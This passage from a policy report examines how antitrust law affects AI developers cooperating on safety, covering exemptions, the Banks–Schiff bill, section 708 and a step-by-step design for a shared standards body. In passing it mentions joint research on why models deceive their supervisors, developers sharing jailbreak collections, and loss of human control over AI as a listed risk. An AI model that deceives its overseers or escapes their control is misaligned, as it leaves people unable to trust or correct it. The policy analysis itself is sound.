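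The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, put more weight on rivalry. At a conference in New York on 17 September, she raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Law360 summed up her position in the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official at the same event said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In an extract published by the European Commission, Ribera said a key aim had been to stop big technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI.

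The two positions are compatible if public authorities set the pace and companies compete within it, but they leave little room for developers to set it themselves. The Commission and the CMA are likely to discuss any such agreement with each other, because the EU and the United Kingdom signed a competition cooperation agreement in early 2026.

A complaint could come from a European rival. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and others accused American developers of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Hua and Belfield note that determined complainants drove many of the Commission's investigations, including those into Google and Microsoft.

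## Legal protection that exists, and the dispute over an exemption

Several American laws and procedures give companies more certainty than the rule of reason does, but each protects only particular companies from particular plaintiffs. They work fairly well for joint research and testing. Only a little-used section of the Defense Production Act comes close to protecting an agreement between AI developers to slow down, so some people want Congress to pass an exemption.

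### Joint research and standards bodies

In the early 1980s, American companies complained that fear of treble damages kept them from pooling their research as Japanese competitors did. Congress responded by passing the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards bodies in 2004.

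A joint venture that qualifies gets two kinds of protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, even if the companies have not disclosed it to anyone. If they also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. For a $50 million loss, the companies would owe roughly $50 million instead of $150 million. The notice names the parties and describes the venture's aims, and the government publishes it. MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, has filed such notices.

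The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, and Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety collaborations could qualify. Two developers could, for example, pool computers to study why models deceive the people supervising them. But the Act does not cover a promise to limit each company's research outside the venture, except to protect the venture's secrets. Felstead notes that it also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it does not protect a coordinated pause. He suggests amending the Act to allow temporary output restrictions, subject to review, in response to a specific danger such as a newly discovered capability.

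Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the Act is of little use for AI security because the work moves too fast for formal contracts. That is true when an engineer needs to warn a rival immediately, but less true of a planned series of joint tests, because the companies have time to sign an agreement and file a notice.

The 2004 amendment gives a standards body the same two protections when it writes a voluntary standard or tests products against one. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus. However, the amendment's definition of a standards body excludes the companies that take part. If the amendment had existed when Hydrolevel sued, and ASME had qualified and given notice, ASME would have owed only Hydrolevel's actual loss, but McDonnell & Miller would still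 have faced treble damages. This gap makes sense because the participating companies are the ones that profit from a rigged standard.

The gap matters for the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. If the three companies control it, it may not be balanced enough to qualify for protection. The Justice Department had the same concern about the security software testers' association. Even if the body qualifies, a plaintiff can still sue the three companies for treble damages over its standards. The companies could file a separate notice for joint research, which would cover designing the tests but not a rule about when members may release a model.

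### Asking the agencies first

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The company must make the request before starting the plan and describe the plan in detail. The Department may say that it has no present intention to sue or that it might sue, or it may decline to answer. It normally publishes both the request and its reply.

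The FTC offers advisory opinions. The commissioners may answer a question themselves if it is new or important to the public, and agency staff may answer others. If the commissioners change their minds, they will not take action against a company that relied on their opinion in good faith and stops the conduct when told to. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners.

A state or a private plaintiff can still sue after either kind of answer, although a judge might find the agency's reasoning persuasive. The Justice Department can also change its view. In 2015 it issued a favourable letter on a patent policy at IEEE, a standards body for electronics. In 2020, under different leadership, it supplemented the letter and called parts of the analysis outdated.

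Just Security also complains that these procedures often take months, but they can be faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the two agencies issued a joint statement on collaboration between competitors, which the law firm Pillsbury cites as guidance that recognised the benefits of cooperation. In it, they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI safety without new legislation.

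A request to approve a common test would have a reasonable chance of success if the developers published the results and let outsiders take part. A request to approve a pause would probably fail, because the Department would have to say it did not object to an output restriction. The developers would also have given anyone who wanted to sue a detailed, public description of the pause.

### Petitioning government, and obeying it

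The right to lobby together, which protected the railways in *Noerr*, requires no application or notice. Lawyers call it Noerr-Pennington immunity, after *Noerr* and *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court recognised that it also covers petitions to agencies and courts, but not sham petitions. The plaintiffs alleged that large trucking companies had opposed their rivals' applications for operating rights regardless of merit, to keep those rivals out through delay and expense.

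A petition is not a sham merely because the petitioner wants to hurt a competitor. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a billboard company persuaded a city to restrict new billboards, which kept out a newcomer. The Court protected the lobbying because the company wanted the restriction itself, not just the delay that the process would cause its rival. If Congress required licences for advanced AI, developers could jointly ask the regulator to set a demanding test. But they could lose their immunity if they opposed every application from small developers just to delay them.

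Immunity does not cover lobbying a private standards body, as the Supreme Court held against the steel company in *Allied Tube*. It also does not cover an arrangement that officials merely encourage. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), major oil companies had bought surplus petrol in the Midwest to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval could not give the companies immunity, because Congress had provided a formal approval procedure and the companies had not used it.

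A binding legal duty gives much better protection, because a company that obeys an order has not made an agreement with its competitors. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days, and Anthropic needed no antitrust exemption to comply. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request was not an order, but OpenAI could accept it without coordinating with competitors. If OpenAI and Google had promised each other to accept all such requests, the government's involvement would not necessarily have protected them from antitrust liability.

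Companies can still face antitrust liability for agreeing with rivals on choices that a legal duty leaves open. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in early December 2026 the White House SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Each developer can do this without consulting its rivals. If developers agreed on which auditors to use or how much to pay them, they would have to defend that agreement without relying on the deadline.

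### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate under government supervision when national defence requires it. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The President, or an official acting for the President, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. The government invites companies to develop an agreement. An official chairs the meetings, which are normally open to the public, and keeps a full record.
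3. The Attorney General consults the FTC chair and finds in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do the job.
4. The approved agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government monitors it.

The companies then have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, under state and federal law, for anything they do within the agreement's terms. They have to prove that they followed those terms and the rules of the procedure. They lose the defence if the other side shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

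The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement among makers and distributors of medical supplies. The Maritime Administration has long used it to arrange shipping for the armed forces. In both cases the government wanted to increase supply or speed it up. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be a new use, and opponents could question whether it helped national defence. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, so an agreement to hold back models that can attack power grids might fit.

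Section 708 is the closest existing law to the "narrow waiver" that Amodei asked for in September. Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC has a general power to waive the Sherman Act, and even if both had promised not to sue, the subscribers in *Buist* still could have. But only the President can start the section 708 process, so developers cannot use it if the administration distrusts their motives.

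The table applies each route to two things developers might want to do.

| Route | A shared safety test | A promise to delay models |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation statutes | Good protection for a qualifying body, less for its members | None |
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Likely to help if the process is fair | Unlikely to be favourable |
| Petitioning government | Covers asking for a compulsory test | Covers asking for a legal limit, but not agreeing to observe one early |
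| Binding legal duty | Covers a test that the law requires | Covers a delay that the law requires |
| Section 708 | Possible, but the procedure is elaborate | The closest fit, if the President approves |

### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

From April 2000 to December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained how they would analyse such arrangements. The guidelines contained two "safety zones" that protected collaborations from challenge by the agencies. The first covered most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. The second covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the skills, equipment and incentive to do comparable research.

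The second zone could have helped AI developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had started a joint project on detecting deception in models, they could have pointed to Google, Meta and other companies able to do similar work. If all the leading developers had joined, they would have had more trouble finding three other companies with that ability. Neither zone covered agreements that are unlawful per se, so the guidelines would not have protected a promise to slow down.

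The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they no longer considered them reliable for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, from the law firm Wiley. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to remove old guidance, and says the agencies told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, apparently because they had run out of time to write a replacement. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, as chair, he said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance.

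He made that comment when the FTC and the Justice Department opened their inquiry into new guidance. The agencies asked for comments by 24 April on subjects including algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing, but did not single out AI safety in their announcement. Just Security reports that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and scholars at two other think tanks still urged them to address cooperation on AI security. Some of these groups usually favour less regulation, so support for clearer guidance extends well beyond AI developers and people who want to slow them down.

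The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August 2026, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in mid-November. The agencies do not appear to have published even a draft replacement for the 2000 guidelines.

### The case for a narrow exemption

One reason for an exemption is that some useful precautions work only if competitors take them together. The best-developed example concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. American developers say Chinese companies have used this method on a large scale to copy their best models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months.

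A developer might protect a powerful new model from copying by first releasing it only to trusted customers. That does little good if a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone, because a copier needs access to only one of them. The developers could solve the problem by agreeing to limit their releases, but a court might hold that agreement illegal per se. Developers face the same difficulty if they want to give the government more than the 30 days requested in an executive order to examine unreleased models. A company that volunteered 90 days would fall behind competitors that did not.

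There is also some evidence that antitrust law has stopped developers from discussing these problems. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. This is stronger than Anthropic's 2024 request for clarity, because Meserole identified a particular discussion that did not happen. But he represents the companies that would benefit from an exemption. Distillation also threatens their sales, so his testimony shows less about how antitrust law affects safety work that would cost them money.

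Supporters add that guidance alone is not enough. They point out that Congress still found it necessary to pass the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months after the agencies' statement on cyber threats, and that this is a long time in AI.

The case for an exemption would look weaker if the Justice Department quickly approved a detailed plan for joint safety work, or if courts dismissed private suits over such work early. It would look stronger if companies provided records of valuable projects they had abandoned on legal advice.

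### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to provide an exemption. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a matching bill in the House. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary with the same title as the bill, presents the bill mainly as a response to distillation. According to the summary, current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats.

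The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than sharing information about threats. One part protects companies that exchange information or help one another deal with a listed risk. Another protects agreements aimed at "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, which could include a coordinated pause.

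The listed risks include theft or dangerous use of AI by certain foreign countries, such as China and Russia, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. They also include serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, unauthorised access, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates another listed danger. The last risk resembles Amodei's concern in the essay that led to *Buist*.

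The bill sets several conditions:

- **Purpose.** The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. Other purposes may account for no more than an insubstantial part of what they do.
- **Proof.** A company that claims the exemption has to prove that it met this condition. The plaintiff does not have to disprove it.
- **Notice.** Before companies delay or limit AI together, they must tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk concerns them and what they plan to restrict.
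- **Internal controls.** A company that receives information or help must have reasonable controls on its use for other purposes.
- **Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the companies if they fail to prove their purpose, or if their conduct is likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Just Security concludes that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Its authors have a stake in the bill because their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. The purpose test is demanding. If a pause also saved each developer $2 billion in computing costs, a plaintiff would argue that money was more than an insubstantial part of the reason. A court could hardly decide that without reading the companies' emails, so they might still face a long lawsuit despite the exemption.

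The bill's other safeguards are weaker than they look. Companies must notify the Department of a delay but don't have to wait for approval, and the bill doesn't limit how long the delay can last. Three developers could notify the Department on Monday that they will hold back their best biology models for two years, and begin on Tuesday. The notice is also exempt from public disclosure, so customers might not know why better models had stopped appearing. A short waiting period, an expiry date and a public summary would fix most of these problems without revealing anything dangerous.

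The bill's treatment of boycotts may be a drafting mistake. It explicitly excludes price fixing, market division and boycotts from its protection for sharing information, but not from its protection for agreements to delay AI. It also does not require that companies limit only their own AI. Three companies that rent out computing power might therefore argue that they could jointly refuse it to a developer they considered reckless, though they would still have to prove their purpose. The sponsors could easily add the missing limits.

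The last condition could make a pause hard to sustain. An opponent could argue that if American developers stop, Chinese ones will catch up, which would increase one of the risks on the list. An Attorney General who agreed could ask a court to end the pause even if the companies had acted in good faith.

### Can developers manage without an exemption?

OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption, and the lawyer Evan Miller points to several existing routes that offer varying protection and oversight. The strongest argument for not waiting is that most of what safety researchers want to do together is already lawful. They can design tests, publish results, warn one another about attacks and study dangerous behaviour. Developers can also slow down individually. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of its proposed speed limit to its own work, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

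This view is convincing for testing and research but not for joint limits on development. OpenAI's November proposal for agreed limits on AI's abilities is much closer to an output restriction than is the standards work it had begun by September. If the court in *Buist* dismissed the case because standards work and public endorsements are not an agreement to slow down, developers would have less reason to fear such work. If it allowed a claim based on the standards work alone, OpenAI's confidence would look misplaced.

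Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted guidance from the agencies rather than a statutory exemption. One thought Congress would probably write rules that technology soon made obsolete, and noted that agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Others recommended business review letters. One supporter of guidance wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. At least one respondent would have accepted a formal exemption for explicit coordination.

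Guidance would most help companies that are within the law but cannot be sure of it. It would do little for companies that want to make an agreement the law now forbids, because the agencies cannot change what a court will decide. The agencies can also withdraw guidance as easily as they issue it. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines after 24 years without replacing them. If the agencies issued clear guidance on AI and lawyers still advised against lawful safety projects, the experts would have reason to reconsider an exemption.

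### Suspicion of the request

Ferguson objects less to an exemption by itself than to companies that want one along with new regulation. At Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, he said these companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they want an exemption as well (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

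His argument is strong because each measure could make the other more harmful. If an exemption lets established developers agree to slow down but anyone can enter the market, a newcomer can win their customers by moving faster. Without an exemption, established developers still have to compete with one another, even if costly regulation keeps newcomers out. With both the exemption and the regulation, customers could be left with a few companies that face no newcomers and are allowed to agree to slow down.

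Other officials seem to agree. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, although Amodei had described his request as narrow. The difference matters because permission to discuss safety tests would give companies much less power over customers than permission to set the speed of an industry.

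But the companies' interest in an exemption does not show that their fears are false. A developer that truly wanted everyone to slow down would also need newcomers to follow the same rules, or the newcomers would undo the agreement. The terms the companies accept would be better evidence of their motives. Ferguson's suspicion would be harder to maintain if they supported an exemption that expired quickly, gave a regulator the final decision, and came with rules that spared small developers whose models posed little danger. Resistance to those terms, or internal documents about the money they would save by slowing down, would support his suspicion.

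### Public rules instead of private ones

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. They propose a structure for safety talks to follow until "real leadership arrives in Washington". In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, also argues that self-regulation is not enough, because he wants AI laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. One of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, partly because American antitrust law has long disfavoured exemptions, and supported regulation before models can do harm.

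Public rules have big advantages over an exemption. They bind companies that would never sign an agreement, and voters can remove the people who write them. They also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers that obey a legal speed limit do not need to make agreements with one another.

Three serious proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

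*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models among the features of the SAFE AI Act. It mentions no antitrust exemption, and Jacobs says in it that "no industry gets to police itself". Without an exemption, developers could follow a limit the government set under the Act, but agreeing among themselves on a stricter one would risk antitrust liability.

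The weakness of this position is that public rules would take time. None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Anyone who expects a serious danger sooner has a reason to want an exemption in the meantime. That reason would be stronger if Congress failed to act after further incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and weaker if the government used its existing powers to stop dangerous models promptly, as it tried to do with export controls.

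Some senators tried to pass an exemption faster by adding a narrow one for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). If the Banks–Schiff bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. Schiff has sponsored both a licensing law and an antitrust exemption, the combination that worries Ferguson. But under the MONITOR Act a regulator would decide which models could be released, while the exemption would let companies agree on delays after only notifying the government.

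## Setting up a shared standard or safety body, with a worked example

Until Congress passes an exemption, developers that want a common safety standard have to design one that current law allows. They can borrow much of the design from existing rules. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) sets rules on membership, voting and appeals for the standards bodies it accredits. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy*, written for an organisation in which competitors develop open-source software together, covers what members may discuss and promise. Following these rules avoids many of the faults that plaintiffs have exploited, though it does not make a body immune from antitrust law.

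### Steps 1 and 2: define the danger and choose the mildest remedy

The founders should begin by writing down a danger they can test for, their evidence for it, and why companies acting alone have not dealt with it. They might write that a person with no scientific training could use a model to make a dangerous virus, and that customers cannot check this themselves. A claim like "AI is moving too fast" is too vague to test and leads straight to an agreement to slow down.

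A clear statement of purpose will help the body justify its standard in court. ANSI also requires public notice of a project's purpose, so outsiders can object before members settle on an answer. A first draft that complains about low-priced rivals is a bad sign, and so is one whose drafters agreed on a delay before they described the danger.

The founders then choose the least restrictive measure that would work. They can start with shared research, then consider a common test, then a certificate, and only then any limit on what companies sell. They should record why each milder measure would not work, in case a plaintiff proposes one as an alternative.

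A mild measure such as publishing test results informs customers but may do little for strangers whom a misused model could hurt. That is a good reason for competitors to ask the government for a binding rule, but after *Professional Engineers* it is a poor justification for imposing one themselves. If nobody on the board can explain why publishing results would not be enough, the body has probably chosen too strict a measure.

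### Step 3: settle who belongs, who votes and who hears appeals

Under ANSI's rules, anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, without undue financial barriers. The right to vote on a standard cannot depend on membership of any organisation. For safety standards, no interest group may traditionally make up more than a third of the committee. A body must consider at least producers, users and people with a general interest. It may add groups such as insurers, testing laboratories or the affected public, but not just to get around the one-third limit.

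Suppose a committee has twelve members, four of them developers. Under an example voting rule from ANSI, a majority of members must vote, and two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. If all twelve vote for or against, a standard needs eight votes. The developers can neither pass a standard by themselves nor block one that the other eight support. With six seats, they could block any standard. The limit applies to all producers together, so the founders would have to share the four seats with smaller developers.

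Outsiders may know less about AI models, which could lead to worse standards. The body can reduce this problem by letting developers' engineers advise the committee without giving them more votes. Defining balance is a harder problem. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition and sometimes dramatic differences in how standards bodies apply the idea. A court might therefore reject a formula the founders chose in good faith.

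The federal government has similar expectations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-119*, revised in 2016, covers federal agencies' use of private standards. According to the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings, the circular's minimum requirements include openness, balance, due process and appeals. Members must have enough time to review drafts and access to one another's objections.

ANSI requires a standards body to answer every objection in writing and give reasons. Committee members see any unresolved objections and may change their votes. Anyone harmed by a procedural fault can appeal, and a body that charges for appeals must set a reasonable fee and let people ask for a waiver.

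An internal appeal does not settle an antitrust claim. In August 2026 the Academy Standards Board (2026), which writes forensic science standards, denied that a single stakeholder group dominated one of its committees. It said two appeal panels had agreed with it, but that a procedural appeal could not resolve the appellant's antitrust theories. Warning signs at this step include a rush of new members from one company and an appeal panel made up of the people who made the original decision.

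### Step 4: test results, not methods

A standard should describe what a safe model does and let each developer decide how to achieve it. Developers can then adopt cheaper or better safeguards, and it is harder for members to write their own technology into the rules. ANSI forbids standards that require a proprietary product or a particular testing laboratory. A safety standard may still require independent testing, as long as any competent laboratory is allowed to do it.

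Sometimes a body cannot measure the result it wants. For example, no test can show that a model will never be stolen, so a security standard may have to prescribe access controls. The body can then accept any equivalent method and explain how developers can prove that theirs is equivalent. The standard is probably flawed if a model fails it but nobody can describe what harm that model might do, or if only the founders' models can pass.

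### Step 5: leave adoption, price and release dates to each company

The Linux Foundation makes all its technical requirements voluntary. It bars members from agreeing to avoid competing standards and from trying to stop anyone from selling a product that does not conform. *Appendix 9* of the OpenInfra Foundation, another software organisation, likewise lets members decide whether to use the foundation's work and how much of it to use.

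A reckless developer can ignore a voluntary standard, but members run less antitrust risk if they leave customers, insurers and governments to pressure that developer to comply than if they agree to do it themselves.

Even a discussion of how to pay for safety can lead to an illegal agreement. In one of Felstead's examples, two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford more research. In another, two developers divide the market to avoid duplicating work, with one serving businesses and the other consumers. Courts would probably condemn both agreements per se. An early warning would be a draft press release that sets a single date for every member to adopt the standard, or a question at a meeting about when a rival plans to launch.

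### Step 6: control what information moves, and through whom

The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange covers only vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. Members have used it to share collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, which would partly answer any complaint from outsiders that they were denied urgent warnings.

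A list of permitted subjects works best alongside a list of forbidden ones. The Linux Foundation forbids members to discuss prices, costs, production, capacity, and any company's design or launch plans for a particular product. An AI safety body could not copy this list unchanged, because a warning about an unreleased model may reveal something about its design. The body would need a narrow exception for facts that others need in order to protect themselves.

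An independent evaluator can receive the full report, remove the company's name and launch date, and pass on only a description of the danger and the fix. Each developer can restrict the warning to its safety staff. These precautions take time, and removing the name may not hide the company's identity when only one company could have built the model. The controls have failed if a sales manager receives a safety report, or if a company moves its launch after reading a rival's test results.

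### Steps 7 to 9: seek protection, keep records and review the rules

The founders should seek legal protection before the work begins. Felstead notes that the federal statute on cooperative research protects companies that are making or performing a contract, so the founders should put a joint testing project in writing. They also have to keep their notice to the government up to date. MLCommons filed again in January 2026 after five companies and thirteen individuals had joined and two companies had left, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026).

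A standards body may still have to prove that it qualifies for protection. In the NSS Labs case, the Justice Department said this was a question of fact and too early to decide on a motion to dismiss (Contreras, 2019). Protection can also lapse in practice if the body takes on work that its notice didn't describe. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that prompt business review letters could reassure companies and limit what they do.

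The body should keep records from its first meeting. The Linux Foundation tells members to follow a written agenda and insist on accurate minutes. If a discussion becomes improper, they should protest, leave if it continues, and have the protest recorded. Records can also help a plaintiff, but a body with a lawful purpose usually benefits more from them, because without minutes a jury has only the members' emails and memories. Minutes showing that members discussed viruses won't help them if their messages from the same afternoon are about launch dates.

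Finally, each rule should expire on a set date unless the committee renews it. ANSI normally requires standards to be renewed or revised within five years. That is far too slow for AI, where a test can become useless within months, so a review every six months would be more sensible. Members will find it hard to explain why they kept a rule after the danger it addressed has passed.

### An invented example: four developers and one test

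The companies and figures in this example are invented. Alder has 35 per cent of the market for AI chatbots, Birch 30 per cent, Cedar 15 per cent and Dogwood 5 per cent. Smaller developers share the remaining 15 per cent. Alder and Birch also rent out most of the computing power that the smaller developers use.

The four write a test that measures how much a model helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus. They could use it in four ways:

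| Version | What the four agree to do | Legal test a court would probably apply | Most likely plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the test and publish the results | Rule of reason | A developer that says the test misjudged its model |
| 2 | Certify models that pass | Rule of reason | A developer refused a certificate |
| 3 | Refuse cloud access to uncertified rivals | Per se rule | A rival that lost its computing power |
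| 4 | Stop all releases when one model fails | Per se rule | Subscribers who had to wait for better models |

**Publishing results** is the safest version. Buyers learn something they could not easily find out, and every developer remains free to sell what it likes. The four developers should share results with one another only when they publish them, so that none gets an early look at a rival's progress.

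They would also have to decide who else may publish results. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results of its AI safety test. Such a rule is useful because a developer could otherwise run a test fifty times and advertise only the best score. But if Alder and the others imposed the same ban, a researcher who found that Alder's model had become more dangerous after an update could not warn customers. Requiring a clear "unofficial" label would prevent most of the confusion while still allowing truthful criticism.

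**Certifying models** adds the risk of shutting out a good product. Together the four have 85 per cent of the market, so a plaintiff could easily show market power. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the scheme harmed competition, for instance by showing that Birch's employees rigged the test against a cheaper model. The developers would have a strong defence if independent laboratories did the testing, outsiders paid the same fees as members, and uncertified models remained on sale. If the four also promised to sell only certified models, the scheme would begin to limit output.

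**Refusing cloud access** makes the certificate a condition for staying in business, and closely resembles the boycotts that courts condemn per se. The developers might argue that the rule of reason should apply because the refusal protects their own cloud businesses from liability. That could justify Alder's own policy on dangerous customers, but it would not explain why Alder needed Birch's promise. Cedar and Dogwood would also be at risk if they joined the agreement, even though they have no computing power to withhold.

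**Stopping all releases** is the hardest version to defend, because Alder would have to hold back a model that passed if Cedar's failed. The four could reduce the restraint by warning one another about the failure and letting each decide whether to test again.

The rule might also weaken the incentive to make models safe. In version 1, Cedar loses customers to Alder if its model fails. In version 4, Alder's better model cannot reach those customers until the pause ends, so Cedar loses less if its model fails.

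### What the four could owe

Suppose the four have 10 million subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year in total. If a joint halt to releases makes the service worth 5 per cent less than it would have been under competition, each subscriber loses $1 a month, and together they lose $120 million a year. A court would treble a year's loss to $360 million and add the plaintiffs' legal fees.

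Any of the four could have to pay the whole amount. If subscribers are divided in proportion to market share, Dogwood's pay it about $141 million a year, and the trebled award is more than two and a half times that. If the other three settled for a total of $100 million, Dogwood could still owe $260 million.

If only actual damages applied, the award would be $120 million plus interest and legal costs. After the same settlements, Dogwood would owe about $20 million plus interest and legal costs. A notice to the government could therefore save a small developer from bankruptcy, though the case would still be expensive.

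But the four developers probably could not get that reduction for the versions where they need it most, because the research statute would not cover the joint refusal of cloud access or the halt to releases. A properly notified project to design the test and publish results has a good chance of qualifying, but it would cause subscribers little or no loss anyway. For certification, the reduction could help the body but not the developers.

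### Where the example is uncertain

The 5 per cent loss is a guess, and the award depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent the trebled award would be $72 million, and at 10 per cent it would be $720 million. Losses would also vary between subscribers, which would make it harder for one lawsuit to represent all 10 million of them. Someone who uses a chatbot only to correct spelling, for example, might have lost nothing.

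The market shares are also open to argument. If customers readily switch to free models that they run on their own computers, the relevant market may be larger and the four's combined share may be much less than 85 per cent. A smaller share would help them under the rule of reason, and might help them argue that the per se rule does not apply to a joint refusal of cloud access. It would help less with a halt to releases, because courts can condemn a plain output restriction without measuring market power.

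A court is more likely to apply the per se rule to a halt to releases, but it might hesitate if the halt lasted two weeks, covered only models with the same flaw, and gave the developers time to build a shared fix.

The four versions could also overlap. Suppose the developers agree only to publish results, and a month later Alder and Birch each stop renting computers to developers with poor scores. Either company could lawfully make that decision alone. If both changed their policies in the week after a board meeting, a jury would have to decide whether each had responded independently to the published results or the two had agreed to act together.
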